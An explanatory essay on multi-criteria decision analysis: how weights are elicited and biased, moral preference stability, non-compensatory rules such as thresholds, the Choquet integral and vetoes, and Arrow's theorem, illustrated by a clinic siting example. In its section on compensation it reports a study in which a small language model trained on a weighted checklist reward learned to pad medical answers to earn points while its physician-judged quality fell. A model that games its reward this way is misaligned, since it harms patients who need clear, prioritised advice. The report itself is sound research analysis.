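| Trade-off weighting | How many residents must a site with a building score of 3 serve to equal one that serves 20,000 with a score of 6? | 65,000 |

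An authority with settled preferences should land on the same side of the threshold whichever question it answers.

### Why importance needs a range

A criterion's weight measures the value of moving from the worst to the best option on that criterion, so it depends on how far apart the options are. Someone choosing among cars with nearly identical crash ratings should give safety a tiny weight, even if they care about it more than anything else, because picking the safest car would barely make them safer. If one of the cars had no airbags, safety should get a large weight, even though the buyer's values are the same. When people are asked "How important is safety?" without a range, they can only report a general attitude, which the weighted sum then treats as a rate of exchange.

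Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed 61 environmental and energy applications and found some odd results. In a wind farm study, one stakeholder's weights made a single point of public acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 10, worth seven times as much as a difference of 117 million euros in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but it seems more likely that they were comparing public acceptance in general with money in general. In another case, low direct ratings for economic objectives put the most expensive option first, which surprised two of the stakeholders.

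As the example of derelict site D showed, a criterion's weight should grow when its range does. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people make this adjustment. They varied the ranges and obtained weights both by asking people directly for ratios of importance and by using regression to infer weights from their judgments. People adjusted too little with both methods, and the direct method did worse. Weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than weights for the ranges the experimenters supplied, so the results don't support defending direct rating on the grounds that people have a sensible range in mind when the analyst gives none.

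Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared the three methods described above in two experiments. Direct ratings didn't change with the range at all. Swing and trade-off weights did, but by less than they should have.

Adjusting a weight only partway can produce a different winner than adjusting it fully. Correcting for site D meant raising the weight on building condition from 1/2 to 2/3. If the authority's members had raised it only halfway, to 7/12, A would still have led, by 0.81 to 0.79.

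### When the methods disagree

With swing and trade-off weighting, people at least answer the right question, but the two methods can still give different weights. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991), 200 people weighted criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States. Each used four methods: direct ratios, swing weighting, trade-off weighting and "pricing out", in which people put a money value on a change in each criterion.

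Trade-off weighting, the method that follows the theory most closely, produced the least consistent answers. Ratios and swing weights were fairly consistent and agreed reasonably well with each other. Pricing out disagreed with the other methods but came closest to the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy. Borcherding and colleagues counted this in its favour and recommended using it alongside a more careful, interactive version of trade-off weighting. This is reasonable, but the managers' weights were also elicited, and managers may be more used than other people to thinking about such sites in terms of money, so agreement with their weights is weak evidence that a method captures what anyone else values.

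Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, compared five methods on a familiar kind of decision, choosing a job. Online, 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might realistically take and picked two to five criteria for comparing them. They then weighted the criteria by direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off weighting and AHP, in random order. All five methods gave the same full ranking for 56 percent of participants and the same top job for 69 percent, so for nearly a third, the top job depended on the method. Participants were about equally satisfied with each method's results, so their satisfaction would have been a poor guide to which result to follow.

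Part of the disagreement came from the numbers participants could choose from. On the usual 1-to-9 scale of AHP, people rated their top criterion almost 4 times as important as their second. With direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off weighting, the ratio was only about 1.2 to 1.6. Some participants used a version of AHP with a "balanced" scale, which assigns different ratios to the same verbal labels, so that "strongly more important" stands for 2.33 instead of 5. They still chose each label about as often as people on the ordinary scale did. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that people often use numbers only to rank the criteria, with little thought about how much the criteria differ in importance.

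The choice of scale could easily change the clinic authority's ranking. Suppose its members judge reach to be somewhere between "equally" and "slightly more" important than building condition. That judgment is a 2 on the ordinary scale, which gives reach a weight of 0.67 and puts A first. On the balanced scale it is 1.22, which gives reach a weight of 0.55 and puts B first.

Rounding can also change which option ranks first. In swing weighting, 62 percent of participants used only multiples of ten. If reach gets 100 points, A and B tie when building condition gets 75, so rounding to 70 puts A first and rounding to 80 puts B first.

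Displaying the ranges may not be enough to make people take them into account. In the experiment, some participants saw the ranges during the AHP questions and others didn't, and it made no difference to the spread of their weights. Perhaps neither group took the ranges into account, or perhaps both did because all the participants had worked with them earlier in the session.

### Starting points

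SMART starts by giving the least important criterion 10 points, while swing weighting starts by giving the most important one 100. People tend to stay too close to the number they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) gives the example of someone who ranks four criteria in the same order both times but scores them 10, 20, 35 and 70 with SMART and 50, 70, 80 and 100 with swing weighting. The top criterion gets 0.52 of the weight with SMART and 0.33 with swing weighting. In the paper's experiment, 146 people at universities in Tehran weighted criteria for choosing between a bus, a rapid bus, a taxi and the metro. SMART again gave the most important criteria more weight, and the least important ones less, than swing weighting did.

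Rezaei and colleagues believe that both methods understate the differences between criteria. They favour the best-worst method, which Rezaei developed. People compare the most important criterion with all the others, then all the others with the least important one, in the hope that the two anchors cancel out. This produced the most spread-out weights of the three methods, but it also uses a 1-to-9 scale, and such a scale spread the weights by itself in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment. The case for treating wider spreads as more accurate relies on earlier work with an estimation task that had known answers, whereas the true weights for a commute are unknown.

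Trade-off weighting is also prone to anchoring. People usually raise one figure from its worst level until the two options match, and they may stop too soon. Suppose the authority, on full reflection, would want 70,000 residents to make up for the worse building, which favours B. If its members start at 20,000 and stop at 60,000, A leads by 0.73 to 0.70. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested for this bias with 336 people choosing an apartment. The weights depended on whether the most or the least important criterion was the reference for the comparisons. Using both as references reduced the effect.

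The scores that the weights multiply also depend on how they are elicited. To draw the value function that produces these scores, an analyst may ask which level of a criterion lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. In an experiment with 320 people, *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) found that the analyst's suggested starting point could change the value functions and, through them, the options' totals. Adding an opposite starting point reduced this effect, as did suggesting none. If the clinic authority placed the halfway point of reach at 40,000 residents instead of 50,000, B's reach score would rise to about 0.63, and A would need 0.64 of the weight on reach to win.

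### Splitting and grouping criteria

An analyst can change the weights before asking any questions, by deciding what counts as a separate criterion. Suppose the authority splits reach into two criteria, residents within walking distance and residents within a short bus ride, and each site scores the same on both as it did on reach. If these two and building condition get equal weight, reach has 2/3 of the total and A leads by 0.78 to 0.67. If the authority instead splits building condition into structure and wiring, with the same scores and equal weights, B leads by 0.83 to 0.56.

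People who set their own weights do something similar. Marttunen and colleagues list five experiments on splitting, and all of them found that dividing a criterion changed its total weight, generally upwards. This happened even when the experimenters told people to avoid it. Averaged over a large group, the weight of a single criterion tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of criteria. If the people or models setting the weights behave like this, software that builds its criteria from documents could favour whatever the documents discuss in most detail.

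Grouping the criteria can have the opposite effect. In hierarchical weighting, people first weight broad headings and then divide each heading's weight among the criteria under it. If one heading has two criteria and another has five, and all seven matter equally, the second heading should get 2.5 times the weight of the first. People seldom make the difference that large, so each criterion under the second heading gets too little weight. Marttunen and colleagues call this the asymmetry bias.

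One study examined 61 real applications from 25 countries to see whether such effects, known mostly from students making imaginary decisions, also occur in practice. The cases contained 230 sets of weights, nearly all from hierarchical weighting. In 23 lopsided cases with several sets of weights each, the criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest branch 71 percent of the time. In another 20 sets of weights, the top criterion belonged to a branch that didn't itself have the highest weight, and in 17 of them that branch was the smallest. These results fit the asymmetry bias well but can't prove it, because analysts may give a concern its own small branch when it matters a great deal.

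The weights also varied with the number of criteria. The heaviest criterion had an average weight of 0.40 in lists of five or fewer, but 0.18 in lists of more than fifteen, where most of the others had 0.05 or less. In three of the cases, the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one. A reviewer might not notice that several minor concerns had cancelled out a major one.

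In Marttunen and colleagues' cases, the lowest and highest weights on the main headings averaged 0.15 and 0.43, and only 5 percent of the sets of weights came close to equality. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (2021) counts the tendency to give criteria equal weights among the main cognitive biases, but these results rule out its simplest form, in which people give everything the same weight. People may still start from equal weights and adjust too little, since their real preferences might be even further apart than the weights they gave.

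The same difficulty affects another finding, that environmental headings had an average weight of 0.38 and economic headings 0.22. Stakeholders may have given the answer that sounded more virtuous, but many were there because they cared about the environment, and few would have had to pay for the project.

### The same moral choice on different days

In the examples so far, the question or the list of criteria changed between answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) kept both the same and repeated the questions over time. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only kidney available. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after a transplant. Participants judged 60 pairs a session, in up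 to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features varied to make the pairs harder to recognise.

Three of the six pairs of patients were easy, and on those the 52 people in the analysis chose their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time. On the three hard pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. In the smaller study, with 19 people, only one pair really divided opinion, and people departed from their usual choice on it 10 percent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at all twenty showings of a pair would depart from their more common answer about 41 percent of the time, so most of these people had real but unsteady preferences.

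The closeness of the decision best predicted whether a person's answer would change. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the scores, the more often the person switched, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. On one hard pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for their usual answer. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just as the hard ones did.

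Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, and models of two different people agreed 73 percent of the time. When the researchers simulated a judge who followed fixed rules perfectly, models of that judge's separate sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time. So more than half of the apparent disagreement within a person may come from the difficulty of learning someone's rule from 60 answers.

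*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the main result. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, most often when the pair involved many competing considerations. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more mistakes overall. In the least stable group, the individual models also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

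When an AI system is trained on people's moral choices, the hard pairs of options are the most informative, but a single answer to them is also the least reliable. Easy pairs reveal little about how a person weighs competing values, since almost everyone answers them alike. Most surveys of moral choices ask each question only once, so a system may treat the answer a person gave on one day as a fixed principle. Repeating the questions would at least show which answers are unstable.

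Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, but the choices alone don't show why. Participants may have been working out what they really thought, in which case a system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Some people may also be indifferent between two closely matched patients and pick either one, so their choices can vary even though their attitude is stable.

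A model trained on a person's unsteady answers may still be steadier than the person. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, reviews studies in which a simple weighted sum, fitted to a judge's past judgments, predicted outcomes better than the judge did. In one study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and each judge's model predicted the grades better than that judge did. The usual explanation is that the model keeps the judge's underlying policy and leaves out the day-to-day inconsistency. A model of someone's kidney decisions might do the same, provided the person has a steady policy. But it could not be checked the way the Illinois models were checked against actual grades, because a moral choice between two patients has no later result to compare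 it with.

### When rough weights are good enough

Dawes is better known for a stronger claim, that equal weights can predict better than fitted ones, which casts doubt on whether careful elicitation is worth the effort. At the University of Oregon, he tried to predict how faculty members would rate 111 psychology graduate students from three facts known at admission: test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Predictions from statistically fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students outside the sample used for fitting. Weighting the three measures equally, once standardised, raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the ratings, though he could make that comparison for only 23 students.

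Fitted weights do worse than equal weights when there are too few data to estimate them reliably. According to Dawes, they need about 15 or 20 observations per criterion before they outperform equal weights on new cases. Simulations by several researchers gave similar results, and he cites a 1975 paper by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that analyzed the question mathematically. The exact number depends partly on how the criteria correlate with one another.

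Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment also gives some support to rough weights. They computed another set of weights from only the order in which people ranked their criteria. These weights put the same job first as each of direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and trade-off weighting did for 76 to 78 percent of participants. Any two of those four methods agreed only slightly more often, for 80 to 86 percent. If questions about exact weights add little to a simple ranking of the criteria, an analyst could reasonably skip them.

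This is a good argument where the criteria rise and fall together. A student with high test scores usually has good grades as well, so shifting weight from one to the other leaves the order of the students much the same. The effect is easy to calculate for two criteria with equal spread. Suppose one person weights them 0.5 and 0.5 and another weights them 0.8 and 0.2. If the criteria have a correlation of ρ, the two people's totals have a correlation of

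r = √[(0.5 + 0.5ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)]

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.49 |

These two people would hardly notice that they disagree if the correlation were strongly positive, but they would often rank the options quite differently if it were strongly negative.

Criteria tend to be negatively correlated across a shortlist. With two criteria, once an analyst has removed the dominated options, any option that is better than another on one criterion must be worse on the other. Across all three clinic sites, reach and building condition have a positive correlation of about 0.33, but only because site C is poor on both. Between A and B alone, the correlation is −1. Rough weights are therefore enough to eliminate C, but they don't help the authority choose between A and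 B.

Another difference is that faculty members eventually rated Dawes's students, so he could find out which weights worked. The authority can't check its weights for clinic sites this way, because no later event will show whether a building point was worth 20,000 residents. Dawes did, however, also apply equal weights to a decision without such a test, the choice of a bullet for the Denver police.

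Even so, the authority may only need to know whether a building point is worth more or less than 15,000 residents, which is the 4/7 threshold in terms its members can picture. If they say 30,000 one week and 25,000 the next, B wins both times. If they say 14,000 and then 17,000, the winner changes, and adding decimal places to the weights won't settle which option should win.

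## What a weighted sum cannot express

Even if the authority's members answer every question about weights carefully, and give the same answers a month later, they may not endorse the resulting ranking, because some values don't fit a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

### Compensation

The Government Analysis Function calls the standard methods "classic compensatory MCDA". In a compensatory method, a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for any loss on another. If a building point is worth 20,000 residents, a site whose building scores 0 ties with site B once it serves 170,000 people. Even if a point is worth a million residents, the site ties once it serves a little over 6 million. This is reasonable when a low building score means peeling paint, but not when it means the roof might fall in. A patient's right to refuse a treatment is also not something that good enough results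 can outweigh.

Putting more weight on building condition doesn't solve the problem. Suppose, as before, that the authority would accept no building that scores below 5 and doesn't much care about condition above that. It prefers B to A, whose building scores 4, so a building point must be worth more than 15,000 residents. But it also prefers a building that scores 7 and serves 80,000 residents to one that scores 9 and serves 50,000, so a point must be worth less than 15,000 residents, and no weight can satisfy both conditions. A value function for building condition that rises steeply up to 5 and then flattens would fit both choices, but a building that scores below 5 could still rank first if it served enough residents.

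The weighted sum is also the usual way to combine scores in AI training. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often have one language model, the judge, score another model's answers against a checklist, and use the total as the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) raises a concern about such totals in medicine. An AI risk assessment could closely match a specialist's overall but miss that the patient once took bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make anaesthesia dangerous.

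*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the harm that compensation can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with a weighted checklist as the reward. Its score on checklists of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which the training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to earn easy points by writing long answers. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. The researchers could see the incentive before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

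Changing the weights left the physicians' score at 25.3. Keeping the criteria word for word but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met raised it to 34.9. Rewriting the groups so that a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care, cancelled the group's credit brought it to 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model, probably in part because the reward still adds up the groups. Strict all-or-nothing credit may not be essential, since asking the judge for a single mark on the whole checklist did about as well (36.7). Another language model, rather than doctors, did the final marking. The result also comes from a setting in which training actively searches for easy ways to score points, which a grant applicant can do but a clinic site can't.

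### A balanced option that can never win

Suppose three options have these scores on two criteria: P (1, 0), Q (0, 1) and R (0.45, 0.45). If the first criterion has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are

V(P) = w

V(Q) = 1 − w

V(R) = 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45

Because w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. So P or Q always scores at least 0.5, R always scores 0.45, and no weights put R first. Yet R is not dominated, since it beats P on the second criterion and Q on the first. If the job were interpreting between French and English, and the criteria were skill in each language, R would be the only candidate worth considering, because P and Q would each know only one of the languages.

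On a graph, R lies just below the straight line from P to Q. A weighted sum works like a ruler that slides in from the top right and picks the first option it touches. Changing the weights tilts the ruler, but it always reaches P or Q before R. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for decisions with several objectives, uses the standard term "unsupported" for options like R. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), if the outer edge of the achievable results has no dents, every undominated option can be reached with some set of weights. When the whole edge curves inwards, a weighted sum picks only the two extremes. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found this when it varied the weights, while other formulas reached the options in between.

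How often this matters depends on the list. If R scored 0.55 on both criteria, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. If the criteria hardly conflict, there may be no balanced option for a weighted sum to miss. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to improve the software around AI agents, makes this point about its own benchmarks, where a single candidate was best on both objectives by the last round of one search.

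Sometimes R should lose. If the scores came from careful questions about trade-offs, and the additive form is right, then 0.45 means R offers less than half the value of the full range on each criterion, and P or Q is better. If someone still wants R, either the value functions are wrong or the criteria interact.

Redrawing the value functions can be enough. Multiplying scores instead of adding them gives P and Q 0 and puts R first. When all scores are positive, multiplying them ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms. In 2010 the United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, it replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean so that the three dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells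 us about Africa* describes the aim as making an improvement count for more where a country has less.

The new formula also sets exchange rates, but they are harder to see. In a geometric mean with equal weights, the value of a small gain in longevity, measured in income, is the gain multiplied by the ratio of the income score to the longevity score. For a country that scores 0.6 on longevity and 0.2 on income, 0.01 of longevity is worth about 0.003 of income. For a country that scores 0.8 on both, it is worth 0.01. Longevity is therefore worth less income where income is low, and it's not obvious that anyone would endorse that.

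### When criteria interact

The additive form depends on preferential independence, which means that if two options score the same on some criteria, the level they share should not affect which is better. *Using a new parsimonious AHP methodology combined with the Choquet integral* (2017) points out that most MCDA methods assume this for the whole set of criteria, although it doesn't always hold in practice.

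Suppose the authority is choosing between a site with a late bus and a site with a low rent. If the clinic will open in the evenings, the authority prefers the site with the bus. It prefers the cheaper site if the clinic will close at five, because a late bus is then no use to patients. A weighted sum can't produce both preferences. Opening hours add the same amount to both sites' totals, so they don't change which site ranks higher. To change the ranking, the bus would have to weigh more than the rent in one case and less in the other, but the weights in a weighted sum are fixed.

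The easiest repair is to choose the criteria again. The authority could replace the bus and the opening hours with a single criterion, the number of patients who can get to an appointment in the evening. Revising the criteria is harder when a language model generates the checklist for each new question. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a flat list of weighted criteria ignores the dependencies among them, and it adds a graph of those dependencies, which a person or a model then has to get right.

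### Other rules and what they cost

A minimum threshold prevents high scores on other criteria from compensating for a score below it. The authority removes every site that falls short and ranks the rest by weighted sum. The members must decide which criteria get a threshold, how high to set it and what to do if no site passes. With a threshold of 5, a site that scores 4.9 is excluded however many people it would serve, so a surveyor's small error can determine whether a site is ranked at all.

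More judgments are needed when criteria can be partly met. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a floor of this kind to the training of models that answer questions about images, because a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. So somebody has to label each criterion as essential or additional, count any score below 0.5 as a failure, and decide to allow one partial success but not two. Whether a floor prevents trade-offs also depends on where it applies. In *RUBAS* (2026), a reward scheme for training AI agents to act safely, breaking a non-negotiable rule brings a penalty score on one dimension. A weighted sum then combines the dimensions, so good scores elsewhere may still offset the violation.

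Lexical priority allows no trade-offs, because the most important criterion decides and the next one only breaks ties. It requires only an order of importance, which people find easier to give than weights. But if reach comes first, a site that serves 80,001 people from a derelict building beats one that serves 80,000 from a new building. The natural response is to treat small differences as ties, but this requires a judgment about what counts as small, and it can make preferences intransitive. Suppose differences under 10,000 residents count as ties, and three sites serve 80,000, 72,000 and 64,000 people from buildings that score 4, 5 and 6 for condition. The second beats the first on condition and the third beats the second on condition, but the first beats the third on reach.

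The Choquet integral handles interaction by giving weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. In the bus example, let each feature count as 1 if a site has it and 0 if not. The late bus has a weight of 0.1 by itself, evening opening 0.2 and low rent 0.3, but the bus and evening opening together have 0.7. If the clinic opens in the evenings, the site with the bus scores 0.7 and the site with the low rent 0.5. If it doesn't, they score 0.1 and 0.3. For scores between 0 and 1, the method sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest and computes

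C(x) = Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎) μ(Nᵢ)

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score, x₍₀₎ is 0, Nᵢ is the set of criteria on which the option scores at least x₍ᵢ₎, and μ(Nᵢ) is the weight of that set. All the criteria together have a weight of 1. If each criterion alone has a weight of 0.3, P and Q score 0.3 and R scores 0.45, so R wins. If the weight of every group is just the sum of its members' weights, the formula turns back into the weighted sum.

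Modeling interactions among criteria requires many weights. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) gives the number as 2ⁿ − 2 for n criteria and describes obtaining them all from people as almost impossible even when n is fairly small. *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019) describes a common compromise that allows interactions between pairs of criteria but not among three or more.

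| Criteria | Weights to set, weighted sum | Choquet, pairs only | Choquet, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

The method also needs all the criteria on a common scale, which *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) lists among the method's drawbacks. The formula sorts an option's scores across criteria, so 0.5 on reach has to be exactly as good as 0.5 on building condition, but min-max scaling gives no reason to assume it is.

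Outranking methods such as ELECTRE can include a veto. For each criterion, people set a margin, and an option that loses by at least that much cannot outrank its rival, however strong it is elsewhere. With a veto at 2 building points, site A cannot outrank site B, whatever its reach. If the authority also sets a veto at 30,000 residents, B cannot outrank A either, and the two sites are treated as incomparable. Besides the weights, the members have to choose these margins and the level of support required for outranking, and they have to accept that such methods allow rank reversals. The veto depends on the gap between two options, so it doesn't set a safety floor and wouldn't apply between two equally derelict buildings.

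### Learning the rule from people's choices

Software can try to infer all this from people's choices, but its designers must first decide which kinds of rule it may learn. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, chose the weighted sum to keep their models "simple and interpretable". Their system learns how well each option serves each value and how much weight different groups give those values. They applied it to 3,492 choices between train routes by 388 travellers in Switzerland, with time, cost and comfort as the values. One set of weights matched 80.7 percent of a traveller's choices on average, and three sets matched 84.5 percent. The largest group, about 262 people, put nearly all the weight on comfort. A second group gave time a weight of 0.70, and a small third group gave cost a weight of 0.89. The second group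 had more than twice the usual share of business travellers, which makes sense, and a reader can make this kind of check only when the weights are visible.

The weights may still mean less than their labels suggest. With a single set of weights, comfort got 0.99. The researchers had defined a more comfortable route as one with fewer changes and more frequent trains, but when a route was better on only one of these, the system could rank either route as more comfortable. That happened in 28 percent of cases, and the researchers suspect that the system ranked comfort in those cases to fit people's choices.

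Their supplement gives an example of the same flexibility. Someone prefers an option that scores (1, 0) on two values to one that scores (0, 1), and prefers (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.7). The first preference requires the first value to weigh more than the second, and the other requires it to weigh less, so no weights fit. Changing the third option's scores to (0.3, 0.3) keeps the order of the options on each value and makes weights of 0.6 and 0.4 work. A weighted sum now fits, but the scores partly reflect the need to make it fit. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions and acknowledge that linear weights are an assumption.

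*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that allow more kinds of rule than a weighted sum. The models first "edit" each feature, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or shrinking large values, and then combine the results. How they edit one feature can depend on the value of another. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person in two sets of kidney choices from the earlier research on moral stability. One set had 15 people who gave about 383 usable answers each, and the other had 40 who gave about 330 each. The researchers also simulated five decision makers who followed rules that people had described using, such as choosing the patient with dependents and comparing years of life gained only if both patients had dependents.

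| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

These are the shares of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, with the editing model represented by its better version. The editing model barely beat the weighted sum on real people. Its lead on the simulated decision makers is unsurprising because they followed the kinds of rule it was built to learn. Another standard model, which fits a curve to each feature, came close with 88 percent.

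The better argument for the new models is that they show how a person reasons. For one participant, P4, years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents, the same kind of interaction as between the late bus and the opening hours. The difference between no dependents and one also mattered much more to P4 than the difference between one and two. The editing model predicted 78 percent of P4's choices and logistic regression 76 percent, a gap well within the variation between test runs. Cousins and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people recognise themselves in such models. Their model still adds up the edited features, so it can represent a veto only by giving one feature a score too large for the others to offset.

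The two models of P4 would still explain some decisions differently. If two patients both have children and differ only in how long they would live after a transplant, the weighted sum favours the one who would live longer. In the editing model, P4 would ignore that difference.

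## What Arrow's theorem rules out when criteria or people are combined

Minimum thresholds, lexical priority, vetoes and the Choquet integral each repair one fault of the weighted sum and introduce another. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some fault is unavoidable for a large class of rules that combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Researchers still disagree about whether his theorem also covers a decision aid that combines several criteria, and much of the disagreement is about what information the aid may use.

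### The five conditions

The Marquis de Condorcet described the underlying problem in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Each voter's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no option is best by majority vote.

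Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet. These conditions carry over to decision aids when criteria replace voters and options replace candidates, as *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, describes.

| Condition | With voters | With criteria |
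|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever the voters prefer | The rule works however the options rank on each criterion |
| Ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | The same |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers x to y, x ranks above y | An option that is better on every criterion ranks higher |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter's preferences always prevail | No single criterion always decides |
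| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y | The order of two options depends only on which is better on each criterion |

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five of his conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles instead of a ranking. The Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each voter's ranking, violates independence because a third option can change how two others rank. Lexical priority violates only non-dictatorship, because the first criterion prevails whenever it separates two options.

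The proof that Bouyssou and colleagues give has two steps. Suppose that a group of voters can get x ranked above y even when everyone else prefers y. Suppose also that the group's members rank the options in the order x, y, z, and that everyone else puts y above both x and z. Then x ranks above y in the combined ranking because the group prefers it, and y ranks above z because everyone prefers it, so x ranks above z. Since we assumed nothing about how the other voters order x and z, independence implies that x ranks above z whenever the group's members prefer it, whatever the others prefer. Similar arguments extend the group's power to every pair of options.

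Next, take the smallest group that can prevail in this way on some pair, say x over y. Some group can, because all the voters together can. If the smallest one has several members, single out one of them, Ana, and suppose the voters have these rankings:

- Ana: x, y, z
- the rest of her group: z, x, y
- everyone else: y, z, x

Ana's whole group prefers x to y, so x ranks above y. Only the others in her group prefer z to y. If z ranked above y, they would be a smaller group that prevails, so z can't rank above y. Then y ranks at least as high as z, and since x ranks above y, x also ranks above z. But Ana is the only voter who prefers x to z, so she has prevailed against everyone else, and by the first step that makes her a dictator.

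The three rankings in the second step are Condorcet's. The proof works because unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle them, so the theorem does not apply where that combination of rankings cannot arise.

### Two meanings of independence

Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in voters' rankings of a fixed list of options. It is easy to confuse with stability when someone adds an option, which the clinic ranking lacked when site D joined the list. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four candidates by Borda count, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. One voter ranks them a, b, c, d, and the other two rank them b, a, c, d. Candidate b wins by 11 points to a's 10. If the first voter moves b from second place to last, b drops to 9 points and a wins, although every voter still ranks a and b in the same order as before. The first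 voter, who prefers a to b, could therefore make a win by falsely ranking b last.

Bouyssou and colleagues use the same final rankings to show instability. If c and d withdraw, b beats a again, by two voters to one. This time the list of candidates changes while the voters' rankings stay the same. Arrow seems to have confused this kind of change with the one his condition covers, since he illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote.

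A rule can have one property and lack the other. Suppose the authority ranked any three sites by reach alone and any four by building condition alone. Each list would satisfy Arrow's condition, but adding site D would move B ahead of A. Now suppose the authority added up each site's raw figures instead. Site A would score 8 + 4 = 12 and site B 5 + 6 = 11, and no new site could change either total. But if A served 60,000 people instead of 80,000, its total would fall to 10 and B would lead. A would still have the greater reach and B the better building, so the rule breaks Arrow's condition.

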